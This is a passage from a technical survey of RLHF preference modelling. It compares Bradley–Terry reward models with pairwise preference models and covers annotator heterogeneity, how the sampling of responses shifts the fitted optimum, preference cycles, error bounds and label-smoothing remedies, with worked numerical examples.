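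This complicates the earlier remedies for order effects in networks. When a network receives the responses in the order the annotator saw them, an order-dependent prediction can be correct, since it describes how people actually choose. In the example, the best unrestricted network gives the first response a probability of 0.79 when that response is $y$ and 0.41 when it is $y'$. If the annotators' lean adds a constant to the log-odds, averaging the network's two logits for $y$ removes the lean and returns exactly 0.70. A dataset that stores only the winner and the loser omits the screen order, which is needed both to check that assumption and to make the correction.

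### Conditioning on the annotator

One option is to give the model a description $g$ of the annotator or their group as an extra input. The same proof then shows that cross-entropy recovers $P^*(y \succ y' \mid x, g)$. In the running example, the model returns 0.9 for one group and 0.2 for the other. A developer can combine these probabilities in any proportion, so the groups' unequal shares of the labelled data no longer matter, as long as both groups labelled enough of it.

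Estimating each group's preferences precisely can take many more labels than estimating the population's. Suppose a developer estimates a preference probability from 1,000 labels on comparable pairs, drawn at random from the population. The standard error for the population value of 0.76 is 0.014. The smaller group supplies about 200 of those labels, so its own value of 0.2 has a standard error of 0.028. Matching the precision of the overall figure would take about 4,400 labels in total, unless the developer recruited more people from the smaller group. Describing people in more detail leaves fewer comparisons per group. Five characteristics with four values each define 1,024 groups, so a dataset of 100,000 comparisons has fewer than 100 per group on average. Each group's value is still an average over people who may disagree.

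The extreme case is to condition on each individual. In *To Go Far, Go Together*, Kim and Choi (2026) fit a separate reward model to each user by cross-entropy, but their users were scripted programs with preferences about how a simulated robot moves. Chidambaram and colleagues show that, for real people, the number of varied comparisons each person must make grows with the number of features in the score. With 1,000 features, each person would have to judge at least 1,000 pairs.

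Letting similar people share data reduces the number of comparisons needed from each person. Chidambaram and colleagues assume a small number of hidden types and train one policy per type directly on the comparisons, as in DPO. Their algorithm estimates how likely each annotator is to belong to each type from how well that type's policy predicted the annotator's choices. It then retrains each policy with the annotators weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps. Suppose two types are equally common, and one policy gave each of an annotator's choices a probability of 0.7 while the other gave 0.4. The probability that the annotator belongs to the first type is 0.64 after one choice and 0.94 after five.

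They tested this on two sets of simulated annotators. One set followed opinion polls from four countries, with 32 comparisons per annotator. The other had three personalities, two of them exact opposites, with one comparison per annotator. The table gives the share of held-out preferences that the best-fitting policy for each group ranked correctly.

| Simulated group | One policy for everyone | Types inferred, two options | Types inferred, three options | Types known |
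|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four countries, average | 73.0% | 73.5% | not tested | 74.0% |
| Personality A | 53.2% | 51.5% | 58.4% | 76.0% |
| Personality B, the opposite of A | 51.2% | 55.0% | 58.4% | 77.3% |
| Personality C | 66.6% | 65.1% | 63.4% | 71.0% |

Knowing an annotator's country raised accuracy by only a point on average, so conditioning could help little there. It could help far more with the opposed personalities, because a single policy for everyone did hardly better than guessing for either of them. Using choices among three options made up some of the difference, as the theory predicts, but most of it remained. The last column somewhat overstates the benefit of conditioning, since those policies also had more data.

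Partial information about annotators may still be worth collecting. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* reports that even minimal information can substantially improve results, though reliably learning the best single policy requires full feedback from every type of user.

Conditioning also requires knowing which group the chatbot's user belongs to. Without that information, someone has to decide how to combine the groups' preferences. Weighting them by population share gives back the original 0.76. Chidambaram and colleagues instead look for the policy that minimizes the largest shortfall any group has relative to its own best policy. This protects small groups but somewhat lowers the average result, and no number of comparisons can settle whether that trade is fair.

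## Whether the optimum depends on how responses were sampled

With unlimited data, an unrestricted pairwise preference model has the same optimum whichever prompt distribution $\rho$ and policies $\pi$ and $\pi'$ produced the comparisons, provided the same people judge them. This is because the preference probability is a function of the prompt and the two responses, and changes only if different people label the comparisons. Munos and colleagues count this as an advantage over reward models, arguing that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry reward model depends on $\rho$, $\pi$ and $\pi'$.

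The claim about preference models follows from the earlier proof, because each pair has its own term in the expected loss, which is minimized at the preference probability. If a new policy produces some pair ten times as often, that term is multiplied by ten but its minimum doesn't move. A reward model can't fit the pairs separately, because a response's score affects every comparison that includes it. When no set of scores fits all the pairs, improving the prediction for one pair worsens it for another, and how often each pair appears determines which error adds more to the loss.

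### What a Bradley–Terry fit gets right

Proposition 2 of Munos and colleagues describes what the best reward model does recover. Fix a prompt, leave it out of the notation, and suppose that both responses come from the policy $\pi$. The average win rate of a response $y$ is the probability that an annotator prefers it to a response drawn from $\pi$:

$$P^*(y \succ \pi) = \sum_z \pi(z)\,P^*(y \succ z).$$

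Let $r^\pi$ be the reward model with the lowest expected loss. For every response $y$ in the support of $\pi$, the proposition says that

$$\sum_z \pi(z)\,\sigma\big(r^\pi(y)-r^\pi(z)\big) = \sum_z \pi(z)\,P^*(y \succ z).$$

The reward model therefore predicts each response's average win rate correctly, even if it is wrong about every individual pair.

The proof uses the rule that the gradient is the prediction minus the label. The derivative of the expected loss with respect to the score of $y$ is proportional to

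$$\pi(y)\sum_z \pi(z)\Big[\sigma\big(r(y)-r(z)\big) - P^*(y \succ z)\Big].$$

At the minimum, this is zero for every $y$, as the proposition states. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (2025) derives similar equations for finite datasets, where the fitted win rates correspond to those observed in the data.

Raising a response's score raises its predicted win rate against any opponent, so a response with a higher score always has a higher average win rate. An ideal reward model therefore ranks responses by how often they beat responses sampled from $\pi$. This win rate is an average over the opponents in the training data, so it depends on the policy that generated them.

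According to Theorem 2, if the best Bradley–Terry fit under some policy $\pi$ gives the wrong probability for a pair $y$ and $y'$, then another policy with the same support leads to a different score difference for that pair. The proof halves the probability of every response except $y'$ and adds the freed probability to $y'$. The old scores then no longer predict the average win rate of $y$, so they can't be optimal under the new policy. This shows only that the score difference between $y$ and some response must change, and that response need not be $y'$.

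The theorem is still true as stated, and a different choice of policy proves it. Suppose the new policy produces $y$ and $y'$ 49% of the time each, and all other responses combined 2% of the time. By Proposition 2, the errors on pairs that include $y$, weighted by how often the other response is sampled, must sum to zero. The other responses contribute at most 0.02 to this sum, so the fitted probability that $y$ is preferred to $y'$ must be within $0.02/0.49 \approx 0.04$ of the truth. Shrinking the 2% brings the fitted probability as close to the truth as we like, so it eventually differs from the old, wrong value. A developer can therefore make a reward model accurate on any one pair by sampling mostly that pair, though this makes it less accurate on other pairs.

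### Three responses in a cycle

Take three responses with

$$P^*(1\succ2)=P^*(2\succ3)=P^*(3\succ1)=\tfrac23.$$

If the policy writes each response equally often, all three have an average win rate of 1/2. Their Bradley–Terry scores are then equal, so the reward model predicts 0.5 for every pair.

Now let the policy write response 1 half the time and the other two a quarter of the time each. Response 3 benefits, because it usually beats response 1 and now meets it more often. Counting a comparison with an identical copy as 1/2, its average win rate is

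$$\tfrac12\cdot\tfrac23+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac13+\tfrac14\cdot\tfrac12 \approx 0.542.$$

Response 1 has a win rate of 0.5 and response 2 has one of 0.458. To find the scores, set the score of response 1 to zero. It meets responses 2 and 3 equally often and has a win rate of one half, so their scores must be $-d$ and $d$ for some $d$. The equation for response 2 reduces to

$$2\sigma(-d)+\sigma(-2d)=\tfrac43,$$

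which gives $d \approx 0.168$. The reward model puts response 3 first and response 2 last, although annotators prefer 2 to 3 two times out of three.

| Comparison | Preference probability | Bradley–Terry, equal sampling | Bradley–Terry, weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/4 | Bradley–Terry, nearly always response 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 over 2 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.67 |
| 2 over 3 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
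| 3 over 1 | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.54 | 0.67 |

The pairwise optimum is 2/3 for all three comparisons under each of these policies. In the last column, the policy almost always writes response 1, as it might after long training, and responses 2 and 3 are equally rare. The reward model is then right about comparisons that include response 1 but badly wrong about the comparison between responses 2 and 3.

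### A reversal without a cycle

Sampling can change the ranking even when annotators' preferences contain no cycle. In *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) describe five people who rank three responses. Two rank them $y_1, y_2, y_3$ from best to worst, and three rank them $y_3, y_1, y_2$. Response $y_3$ beats each of the others by three votes to two, but $y_1$ has the best average rank because everyone prefers it to $y_2$. The researchers conclude that a policy fully trained against a Bradley–Terry reward model would always produce $y_1$.

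That conclusion depends on how often $y_2$ appears. Let $w$ be its share of the sampled responses. The average win rate of $y_1$ minus that of $y_3$ is

$$0.4\,w - 0.1\,(1-w) = 0.5\,w - 0.1,$$

so $y_1$ has the higher score only if $w$ is above one fifth. With equal sampling, $y_1$ comes first. Training then makes $y_2$ rarer, since it has the lowest score. Once its share falls below a fifth, a reward model fitted to fresh comparisons puts $y_3$ first. Nobody has changed their mind about anything. The pairwise optimum is 0.6 for $y_3$ over $y_1$ throughout.

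Adding paraphrases of a response has the same effect as sampling it more often. If $y_2$ makes up a tenth of the responses and someone adds reworded versions until their combined share passes a fifth, $y_1$ overtakes $y_3$. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* proves that the standard way of fitting a reward model is sensitive to such near-copies and proposes a weighted objective to correct for them. In an experiment with language models as annotators, adding near-copies changed the standard fit significantly more than the weighted one. Weighting lets a developer choose the distribution that the reward model reflects, which is often worth doing, but the scores still depend on that choice.

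A reward model can also reverse the direction of a preference between groups of responses. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) constructs an example in which the policy samples four responses, divided into two groups, with probabilities 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The true preferences favour the first group on the paper's measure of bias, but the best Bradley–Terry fit gives that group the lower average reward. Someone who inspected the rewards would wrongly conclude that annotators favoured the second group.

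Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how much this can harm the final policy. They assume that each person follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities, and define distortion as the worst-case ratio between the best average utility any policy could achieve and the average utility of the trained policy. Distortion depends on $\beta$, which measures how sharply people's choices respond to differences in utility. For Nash learning it is about $\beta/2$, whatever the distribution of comparison pairs, and no method can guarantee better. For RLHF and DPO it is at least about $\beta$. When a KL penalty keeps the policy near its starting point, the distortion of RLHF and DPO can grow exponentially with $\beta$ or be unbounded, depending on how the pairs were sampled. These are worst cases, so we can't infer from them what happens on a typical prompt.

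### The closest Bradley–Terry model

The decomposition of the loss into entropy and KL divergence explains what the reward model is doing in these examples. Pukdee and colleagues show that minimising the Bradley–Terry loss is the same as minimising

$$\sum_{\{y,y'\}} f(y,y')\;\mathrm{KL}\Big(P^*(y\succ y')\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\Big),$$

where $f(y,y')$ is the share of comparisons that involve the pair, regardless of who won. If some set of scores reproduces every preference probability, the minimum is zero. Otherwise, training finds the Bradley–Terry model with the smallest average divergence from the truth. Pukdee and colleagues call it the KL projection of the true preferences onto the Bradley–Terry family. The pair frequencies determine how the average weights each divergence, so they determine which Bradley–Terry model is closest.

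In the cycle with weights 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, two fifths of the comparisons between different responses are between 1 and 2, two fifths between 1 and 3, and one fifth between 2 and 3. Predicting 0.5 everywhere would give a divergence of 0.057 on each pair. The fitted model lowers this to 0.032 on the two common pairs and raises it to 0.127 on the rare one, for a weighted average of 0.051. This small improvement requires predicting the wrong favourite between 2 and 3, which make up a fifth of the comparisons.

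Pukdee and colleagues tested the projection with 16 synthetic items. They took preferences that followed the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, then altered them so that no scores could reproduce them, while keeping the closest Bradley–Terry model the same. They trained a small network on samples from each version. The table gives the average absolute error of the network's predicted probabilities.

| Comparisons | Preferences that follow Bradley–Terry | Altered preferences |
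|---|---|---|
| 128 | 0.069 | 0.102 |
| 8,192 | 0.043 | 0.081 |
| 131,072 | 0.028 | 0.066 |

The learned scores approached the same target in both cases, and with the most data they were no further from it under the altered preferences. The probabilities stayed much less accurate under those preferences because even the target scores gave incorrect probabilities. The experiment confirms that training finds the projection, but it doesn't vary the sampling while holding the preferences fixed, so the evidence that the optimum depends on sampling still comes from the proofs.

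The optimum can also depend on sampling when a pairwise model can't represent the true preferences. In the earlier example, where a model must give the same output for two pairs with preference probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, the best output is 0.6 if the pairs are equally common and 0.75 if the first is three times as common. Munos and colleagues accordingly restrict their claim to "perfect representations" and accept that an approximate model may depend on the data distribution. The independence comes from the model's freedom to fit each pair separately, and reading both responses together is a way to provide that freedom.

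### When nothing is lost

A reward model recovers the preference probabilities exactly when each response has a positive strength $h(y)$ such that, for every pair in the data,

$$\frac{P^*(y\succ y')}{P^*(y'\succ y)} = \frac{h(y)}{h(y')}.$$

Pukdee and colleagues prove that this condition is necessary and sufficient. When it holds, the score is $\ln h(y)$ and the minimum divergence is zero however the pairs are weighted, so the best reward model depends on the sampling no more than the pairwise optimum does.

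Three responses are enough to check whether the Bradley–Terry model holds. If it does, the strengths cancel when we multiply the odds of 1 over 2, 2 over 3 and 3 over 1, and the product is 1. In the cycle above, each of the odds is 2, so the product is 8. The earlier population, in which half the people had strong preferences and half were indifferent, has no cycle, but its product is about 1.9, so the model fails there too.

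One way of collecting data satisfies the condition automatically. Suppose a developer draws the winner from a "good" generator $p_+$ and the loser, independently, from a "bad" generator $p_-$. Pukdee and colleagues show that the best score is

$$r(y)=\ln\frac{p_+(y)}{p_-(y)}.$$

For example, suppose the good generator writes $y$ 30% of the time and $y'$ 20% of the time, while the bad one writes $y$ 10% and $y'$ 20%. Among records that compare $y$ with $y'$, those where $y$ wins outnumber those where $y'$ wins by $0.3\times0.2$ to $0.2\times0.1$, or 3 to 1. The scores of $y$ and $y'$ are $\ln 3$ and 0, which give the same odds.

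In synthetic data where the label records where a response came from, no annotator has judged anything. The scores show which generator probably wrote a response, and they change whenever the developer changes a generator. The optimum of a pairwise preference model trained on the same records changes too. The claim that sampling doesn't matter therefore holds only when someone judges each pair after it has been drawn.

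Pukdee and colleagues suggest that a strong dependence between winners and losers, as when someone writes the winner by editing the loser, is a sign that the Bradley–Terry model may not fit. This sign isn't conclusive, because human comparisons usually show some dependence even if annotators follow the Bradley–Terry formula exactly, since the chance that a response wins depends on what it was compared with. The product of the odds is a more direct test, but it requires many labels on all three pairs.

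Even with a perfect fit, maximising the reward can also produce a different policy from maximising the chance of being preferred. Munos and colleagues give an example in which three responses have exact Bradley–Terry scores of 0, $\ln 9$ and $\ln 2$. Suppose the policy must write the first response twice as often as the second. The highest average reward comes from never writing the third, which gives $\tfrac13\ln 9 \approx 0.73$, compared with 0.69 for always writing it. Yet annotators prefer the third response to that policy's output with probability 50/99, slightly more than half. The KL penalty in RLHF can impose a similar but looser constraint.

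### How often preferences break the form

Exact agreement with the Bradley–Terry model would be a coincidence. With three responses, the three preference probabilities can vary freely, but the model requires the odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A to multiply to 1. This holds only on a two-dimensional surface in the three-dimensional space of possible probabilities, so the important question is how large the departures are.

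Most of the debate has been about cycles, the most obvious departures. They can arise from averaging people with consistent rankings, and also within one person. Colaço Carr, Panangaden and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems*, recall May's 1954 observation that one person's preferences can cycle when they weigh several features. Suppose an annotator picks whichever response is better on two out of three qualities. From best to worst, the responses rank A, B, C on accuracy; C, A, B on clarity; and B, C, A on brevity. The annotator prefers A to B for accuracy and clarity, B to C for accuracy and brevity, and C to A for clarity and brevity. Raheja and Pochhi also attribute cycles to different attributes dominating different comparisons.

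Scoring a response's qualities separately doesn't let a model represent cyclic preferences if the scores are later added up. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) makes this point about several extensions of the Bradley–Terry model, including systems with many reward dimensions. These extensions still reduce each response to one number for the final decision.

Liu and colleagues (not the team behind the work on ordinal labels) try to estimate how common cycles are. For three responses, they draw the shares of the six possible rankings at random, with every division equally likely, and about 6% of the simulated populations have a cycle. For larger numbers of responses, they assume that each labeller picks a ranking uniformly at random. With at least three labellers, the probability of a cycle then approaches one exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. They conclude that reward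 models can't fully capture human preferences.

The theorem is correct, but it supports a weaker claim than this. If everyone picks a ranking at random, then by symmetry every preference probability in the population is exactly 1/2, and a Bradley–Terry model with equal scores reproduces all of them. The cycles appear in the majority votes of a finite panel because of chance in who was asked, not in the preference probabilities that cross-entropy recovers. The 6% figure is more relevant because it describes whole populations, but nobody chose those populations to resemble real ones.

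The researchers also quote a 1973 formula for a panel of unlimited size, which gives 25% for three responses. This is too high because the formula treats the majority votes on different pairs as independent. A person who ranks $y_1$ above $y_2$ also ranks $y_1$ above $y_3$ with probability 2/3, and accounting for this dependence lowers the figure to about 9%.

On the other hand, Liu and colleagues count a reward model as adequate if it gives the higher score to the response most people prefer, and they prove that such scores exist whenever the majority preferences contain no cycle. A Bradley–Terry model must also get the size of each majority right. The majority preferences in the earlier five-person example contain no cycle, but a reward model can still rank the responses wrongly. Counting cycles therefore understates how often the Bradley–Terry model fails.

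Evidence from real people is mostly indirect. Zhang and colleagues cite Tversky's 1969 paper on intransitive preferences and a 2017 paper by Agranov and Ortoleva on stochastic choice, and Liu and colleagues cite a 2001 finding of cyclic preferences in real-world data. Munos and colleagues say only that it is a long-standing question whether individuals have non-transitive preferences. These references make it plausible that annotators of chatbot responses sometimes have cyclic preferences, but they don't show how often, which a developer would need to know to decide whether a pairwise model is worth using.

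The Bradley–Terry model can also be read more favourably. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) examines the assumptions under which the model could be correct, and traces its use in RLHF to an older account of how people choose, the Luce–Shepard choice rule. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats the model as a local approximation, in which the score represents whatever aspects of a response the annotators were using on the sampled distribution. This is a sensible description of a useful tool, and it implies that what the score represents depends on how the responses were sampled.

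### What the independence claim leaves out

The pairwise optimum is independent of the sampling policies only within the support of the data. If a new policy adds a fourth response to the cycle above, comparisons among the first three don't determine the model's output for pairs that include it.

The data may also lack comparisons between two responses that each appear in it. If every comparison sets a response from the old chatbot against one from the new chatbot, two new responses may never be compared with each other. An unrestricted pairwise model then learns nothing about that pair, but a reward model can score both responses through their comparisons with old ones. The Bradley–Terry assumption makes this possible, and it is also why a reward model depends on the sampling. If the assumption holds, 99 suitably chosen pairs are enough to link 100 responses and determine all 4,950 preference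 probabilities, while an unrestricted pairwise model needs data on all 4,950 pairs.

Real networks are restricted and generalise from similar texts, so a pairwise network will give a reasonable answer for a new pair, although the theorem doesn't guarantee this. Munos and colleagues train with a KL penalty that keeps the policy near a reference policy, partly because the preference model may be more accurate on responses like those the reference policy generates.

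The claim also holds $\nu$ fixed, treating the choice of annotator as separate from the choice of policy, but in practice a change of policy can change the annotators too. A chatbot that becomes better at programming attracts more programmers. If its users supply the comparisons, programmers become a larger share of the annotators, and the recorded preference probability for the same two responses moves towards what programmers prefer.

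### Keeping a preference model over rounds of training

According to Munos and colleagues, developers who repeat the RLHF loop with comparisons from the new policy have to relearn the reward model completely, because the distribution of responses has shifted. Developers could instead keep a preference model and extend it with the new data.

The cycle illustrates this problem. Suppose the policy starts by writing response 1 half the time, and after each round the developer gives half the probability to whichever response the reward model ranks first. The first reward model favours response 3. Once the policy writes response 3 half the time, a new reward model favours response 2, which beats response 3. The next one favours response 1, which returns the policy to where it started. If the developer instead pools equal amounts of data from all three rounds, each pair is equally common and the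 reward model predicts 0.5 everywhere. A pairwise model fitted in any round would give 2/3 for each comparison, and further rounds would leave it unchanged.

Changing how responses are sampled does not always require relearning the scores completely. If preferences are close to the Bradley–Terry form, the old scores stay nearly right for the responses covered by the old comparisons. Pooling old and new comparisons is also a valid way to fit a reward model, but the optimum then depends on the mixture of policies that produced the data.

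For a preference model, the old comparisons remain valid evidence, since new data from the same annotators have the same target. But training is meant to make the policy write different responses, and the old comparisons may contain few like them, so both kinds of model need new labels for those responses. The preference model's advantage is that it can learn about the new pairs without having to change its predictions for the old ones, at least when the network is flexible enough.

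Munos and colleagues don't test any of this, because they fit their preference model once, to a fixed set of summaries. The nearest evidence comes from studies of models on unfamiliar data. Wang and colleagues' generative pairwise model beat a reward model on such data, but the two models also differed in how they produced their answers.

Pukdee and colleagues measured how well reward models trained on one dataset perform on another. They fitted four linear reward models, each to 10,000 comparisons from a different public dataset, using text representations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They then tested all four on the same UltraFeedback comparisons, which another reward model had relabelled.

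| Training data | Accuracy on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|
| UltraFeedback | 82.2% |
| SHP | 78.4% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 74.8% |
| HH-RLHF | 74.0% |

The choice of dataset clearly matters, since the best and worst differ by eight points. However, the datasets differ in their prompts and label sources as well as in the policies that wrote the responses. The researchers also didn't train a pairwise model for comparison, and this test couldn't have shown such a model's main supposed advantage, because the test labels came from a reward model's scores and so can't contain cycles.

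*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: A Statistical Perspective* (2026) notes that developers often collect comparisons adaptively, so the pairs depend jointly on the prompts, the policy and the annotation method. It describes valid statistical inference under these conditions as a largely open problem.

A direct test would need human comparisons from at least two rounds, with the same pool of annotators assigned at random in both. Researchers would fit a reward model and a pairwise model of the same size to the first round, then measure each model's cross-entropy on the second round before and after adding new data. They would also need to retest both updated models on the first round's pairs, because the claim is that the pairwise model can learn the new comparisons without getting worse at predicting the old ones.

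## What limited data and limited models recover

Real training violates the last two premises of the proof. It minimises the average loss over a finite sample, and the network may be unable to represent the true preference probability. A more flexible network is more likely to be able to represent it, but also more likely to fit noise in the sample.

### One label per pair

If 100 pairs each have a preference probability of 0.7 and a single label, the first response wins in about 70 of them. A model that can fit every pair separately outputs 1 for those 70 and 0 for the other 30, which brings its training loss to zero. But a second label for each pair would disagree with the first 42% of the time, so the model's loss on the new labels would be infinite. If its outputs were 0.99 and 0.01 instead, that loss would be 1.94, far worse than the 0.69 from always answering 0.5.

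A model that had to give all 100 pairs the same output would return 0.70. Real networks fall between this model and one that fits each pair independently, because their predictions for similar pairs depend on shared parameters. If a parameter responds to wrong dates, for example, the labels on some pairs with a wrong date in a response also affect the outputs for other such pairs.

If $n$ annotators judge pairs with the same preference probability $p$, the share who choose the first response has a standard error of

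$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At $p=0.7$ this is about 0.14 for $n=10$ and 0.05 for $n=100$. For large $n$, the resulting excess in expected cross-entropy is about $1/(2n)$ for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1, or 0.005 at $n=100$. For a model with $k$ adjustable parameters, the excess is about $k/(2n)$ if the model can represent the true probabilities and $k$ is small compared with $n$.

Sharing labels across pairs helps only if the pairs are similar enough. Suppose two pairs have preference probabilities of 0.6 and 0.8, with $n$ labels each. Pooling the labels gives an estimate near 0.7 for both, which is off by 0.1 but varies less from sample to sample. The average squared error is $0.01 + 0.1/n$ with pooling and $0.2/n$ without it, so pooling is better only when each pair has fewer than ten labels.

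### How fast the error shrinks

Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, bound the error of preference models that need not follow the Bradley–Terry formula. They assume a finite set $\mathcal{P}$ of antisymmetric candidate functions that includes the true preference probability, and they assume independent comparisons. Let $\hat P$ be the candidate with the highest likelihood on $n$ comparisons. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

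$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\hat P_i - P^*_i\big)^2 \le \frac{2\ln(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n},$$

where $\hat P_i$ and $P^*_i$ are the fitted and true probabilities for the $i$-th training pair. Ye and colleagues print this without the factor of 2, but the argument needs it. With two candidates and $\delta=0.001$, the printed version can fail with a probability of about 0.003.

This covers only the pairs in the training data. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) gives a bound for new pairs from the same distribution:

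$$\mathbb{E}\big[(\hat P - P^*)^2\big] \le \frac{4\ln(|\mathcal P|/\delta)}{n}.$$

It proves this for the probabilities implied by a finite set of policies, but the proof uses only the likelihood and works for other antisymmetric candidates too.

The logarithm comes from counting the wrong candidates that might fit by luck. Suppose a candidate gives 0.5 to every pair and the true probability is always 0.7. For one label, the ratio of the wrong likelihood to the true one has an average square root of

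$$\sqrt{0.7\times0.5}+\sqrt{0.3\times0.5}\approx 0.979.$$

The averages for independent comparisons multiply, so after $n$ comparisons the average is $0.979^n$. By Markov's inequality, the probability that the wrong candidate fits at least as well as the truth is at most $0.979^n$. This bound is 12% at $n=100$ and about 1 in 40,000 at $n=500$. With a million such candidates, the probability that any of them fits at least as well as the truth is at most a million times this bound, which falls below 5% after about 790 comparisons.

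The second bound gives a root-mean-square error of at most 0.026 for a million candidates, 100,000 comparisons and $\delta=0.05$. It is too loose to be useful for a real network. Ye and colleagues trained a preference model with 8 billion parameters on about 700,000 pairs. If each parameter takes 16 bits, the bound on the squared error is about 500,000, but a squared error between probabilities can't exceed 1. The theorem explains why more comparisons help, but networks evidently generalise for reasons that the number of candidates doesn't capture.

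The bound also applies only to the average error. If a pair makes up one in 10,000 comparisons, the model's prediction for it can be completely wrong and add just 0.0001 to the average.

### Margin and connectivity

Pukdee and colleagues ask which comparisons make learning efficient. Their 2026 results concern fitted scores, and they identify two quantities. The margin of a pair is the difference between its true scores. Connectivity measures how well the comparisons tie the scores together:

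$$\lambda = \inf_{f,g}\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[(\Delta_f-\Delta_g)^2\big]}{\mathrm{Var}(f-g)}.$$

Here $f$ and $g$ are candidate score functions, and $\Delta_f$ is the score difference that $f$ gives a pair. The numerator is an average over the training comparisons, and the denominator is the variance across the test responses. Connectivity is low when two candidates can nearly agree on every training comparison and still disagree on the test responses.

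Suppose the responses form two equal groups and only 1% of comparisons cross between them. Adding 1 to every score in one group changes the predictions only for that 1%. The numerator is 0.01 and the variance is 1/4, so $\lambda$ is at most 0.04. The data may determine the scores within each group precisely but leave the gap between the groups uncertain.

Assuming that the true scores belong to the model family, Pukdee and colleagues prove that, for any threshold $k$,

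$$\text{accuracy} \ge \Pr\big(|\Delta^*|\ge k\big) - \frac{D\,C}{k^2\lambda},$$

where $\Delta^*$ is the true margin, $D$ is a constant, and $C$ grows with the complexity of the family and shrinks with more data. An error in the fitted scores reverses a pair only if it exceeds the margin.

The researchers tested how margins and connectivity affected accuracy on their synthetic items. Spacing the true scores evenly, which widened the smallest margins, raised accuracy most when comparisons were few. Choosing losers that were nearly always very bad or very good lowered both connectivity and accuracy, but high connectivity didn't guarantee high accuracy. Optimising the choice of losers for connectivity helped only when the margins were already large. The researchers acknowledge that developers can't easily measure the margin in practice because they don't know the true scores.

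A pairwise model also needs more labels to identify the preferred item when the preference probability is closer to one half. A probability of 0.7 lies two standard errors above one half with about 21 labels for that pair, but a probability of 0.55 requires about 400. An unrestricted pairwise model doesn't need the comparisons to connect all the items, because it fits each pair separately.

A developer can also enlarge the margins by changing how the data are made, but this can change what the model learns. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (2026) shows that margins grow linearly with $N$ when the winner is the best of $N$ sampled responses. If the loser is an independent draw from the same policy, a response better than 90% of samples leads one better than 50% by $(N-1)\ln(0.9/0.5)$ in log-odds. The fitted probability that the better response wins rises from 0.64 at $N=2$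 to 0.98 at $N=8$, although no annotator's opinion has changed. The larger margin is easier to learn but is a worse measure of how divided people are.

### Overfitting over repeated passes

The developers of InstructGPT found that the test loss of a reward model could rise after one pass through the data. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024) reproduce the problem in *Iterative Data Smoothing* with three responses whose true scores are 1, 0 and 0. The data contain a thousand comparisons of responses 1 and 2, but only one of responses 1 and 3. Response 3 wins that comparison with probability 0.27. If it does, minimising cross-entropy raises its score without limit, and a policy that maximises the score will always write response 3.

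When a pair has only one label and the model has a parameter free to fit it, training pushes the predicted probability to 0 or 1. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to cross-entropy, but squared error would do the same. Cross-entropy does make the damage worse, because its penalty for this false confidence on new labels has no upper limit.

Stopping early helps because a single unusual label has little influence at first. Zhu and colleagues show that after one gradient step from equal scores, each response's score is proportional to its wins minus its losses. If response 1 beats response 2 in 731 of the thousand comparisons and then loses once to response 3, the totals are 461 for response 1, −462 for response 2 and 1 for response 3. Response 1 is still clearly first, but the probabilities are wrong because responses 2 and 3 have very different scores despite being equally good. Their scores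 differ because the totals depend on how often the developer compared each response.

Collecting several labels per pair limits the harm from memorisation, because a model that fits each pair separately then predicts the observed share of wins, which is 0 or 1 only if the annotators all agree. But when the total number of labels is fixed, repeated labels leave fewer pairs to learn from. Suppose similar pairs have preference probabilities that vary around 0.7 with a standard deviation of 0.15. One label on each of 1,000 pairs estimates their average with a standard error of 0.014, while ten labels on each of 100 pairs give 0.020. A network that shares information well across pairs should therefore usually gain more from new pairs than from repeated labels.

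### Updating the labels

Iterative data smoothing, proposed by Zhu and colleagues, replaces hard labels with soft ones during training. After each pass, it moves every label part of the way towards the model's current prediction. With a weight of 0.7 on the prediction, a label of 1 becomes 0.72 if the model predicts 0.6. On pairs with many comparisons, the model reaches the observed share of wins before the labels have moved far, while on rare pairs the labels move towards the model's initial prediction of 0.5 before the model has fit them.

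Zhu and colleagues analyse this with an equation whose only resting point is 0.5, so they rely on stopping in time. Their equation follows one label for wins and losses alike, whereas in the algorithm as they write it every record has its own. For a single pair fitted separately, with small steps, the algorithm's log-odds $d$ then settle where

$$d = k\,\big(\mu - \sigma(d)\big).$$

Here $\mu$ is the observed share of wins, and $k$ is proportional to the number of labels on the pair. If $k=1$ for a pair with one label, the winner's predicted probability of winning settles at 0.60. With 100 labels and 70 wins, $k=100$ and the predicted probability settles at 0.69. Adding a fixed penalty of $d^2/2$ to the pair's total cross-entropy would give the same predictions.

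To test the method on networks, Zhu and colleagues treated a large reward model's scores as the truth and used them to generate labels for the HH-RLHF comparisons. Smaller reward models trained the ordinary way began to overfit after one or two passes. With updated labels, the test loss kept falling until training converged. The researchers also found that restoring the best checkpoint after each pass helped. That alone limits how far the loss can rise, so the updated labels may not account for all of the improvement.

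In *Sail into the Headwind*, Rashidinejad and Tian (2024) developed a related technique for policies trained directly on comparisons. They update the labels so that untrustworthy records contribute smaller and smaller gradients. Their full method beat DPO by up to 13.0 points on AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark of chatbot answers, but it also changes the training objective.

### Label smoothing

Label smoothing softens every label by a fixed amount from the start. Wang and colleagues trained their pairwise model this way, giving a weight of $1-\varepsilon = 0.9$ to the recorded winner and $\varepsilon = 0.1$ to the loser. If $z$ is the winner's logit minus the loser's, the loss is

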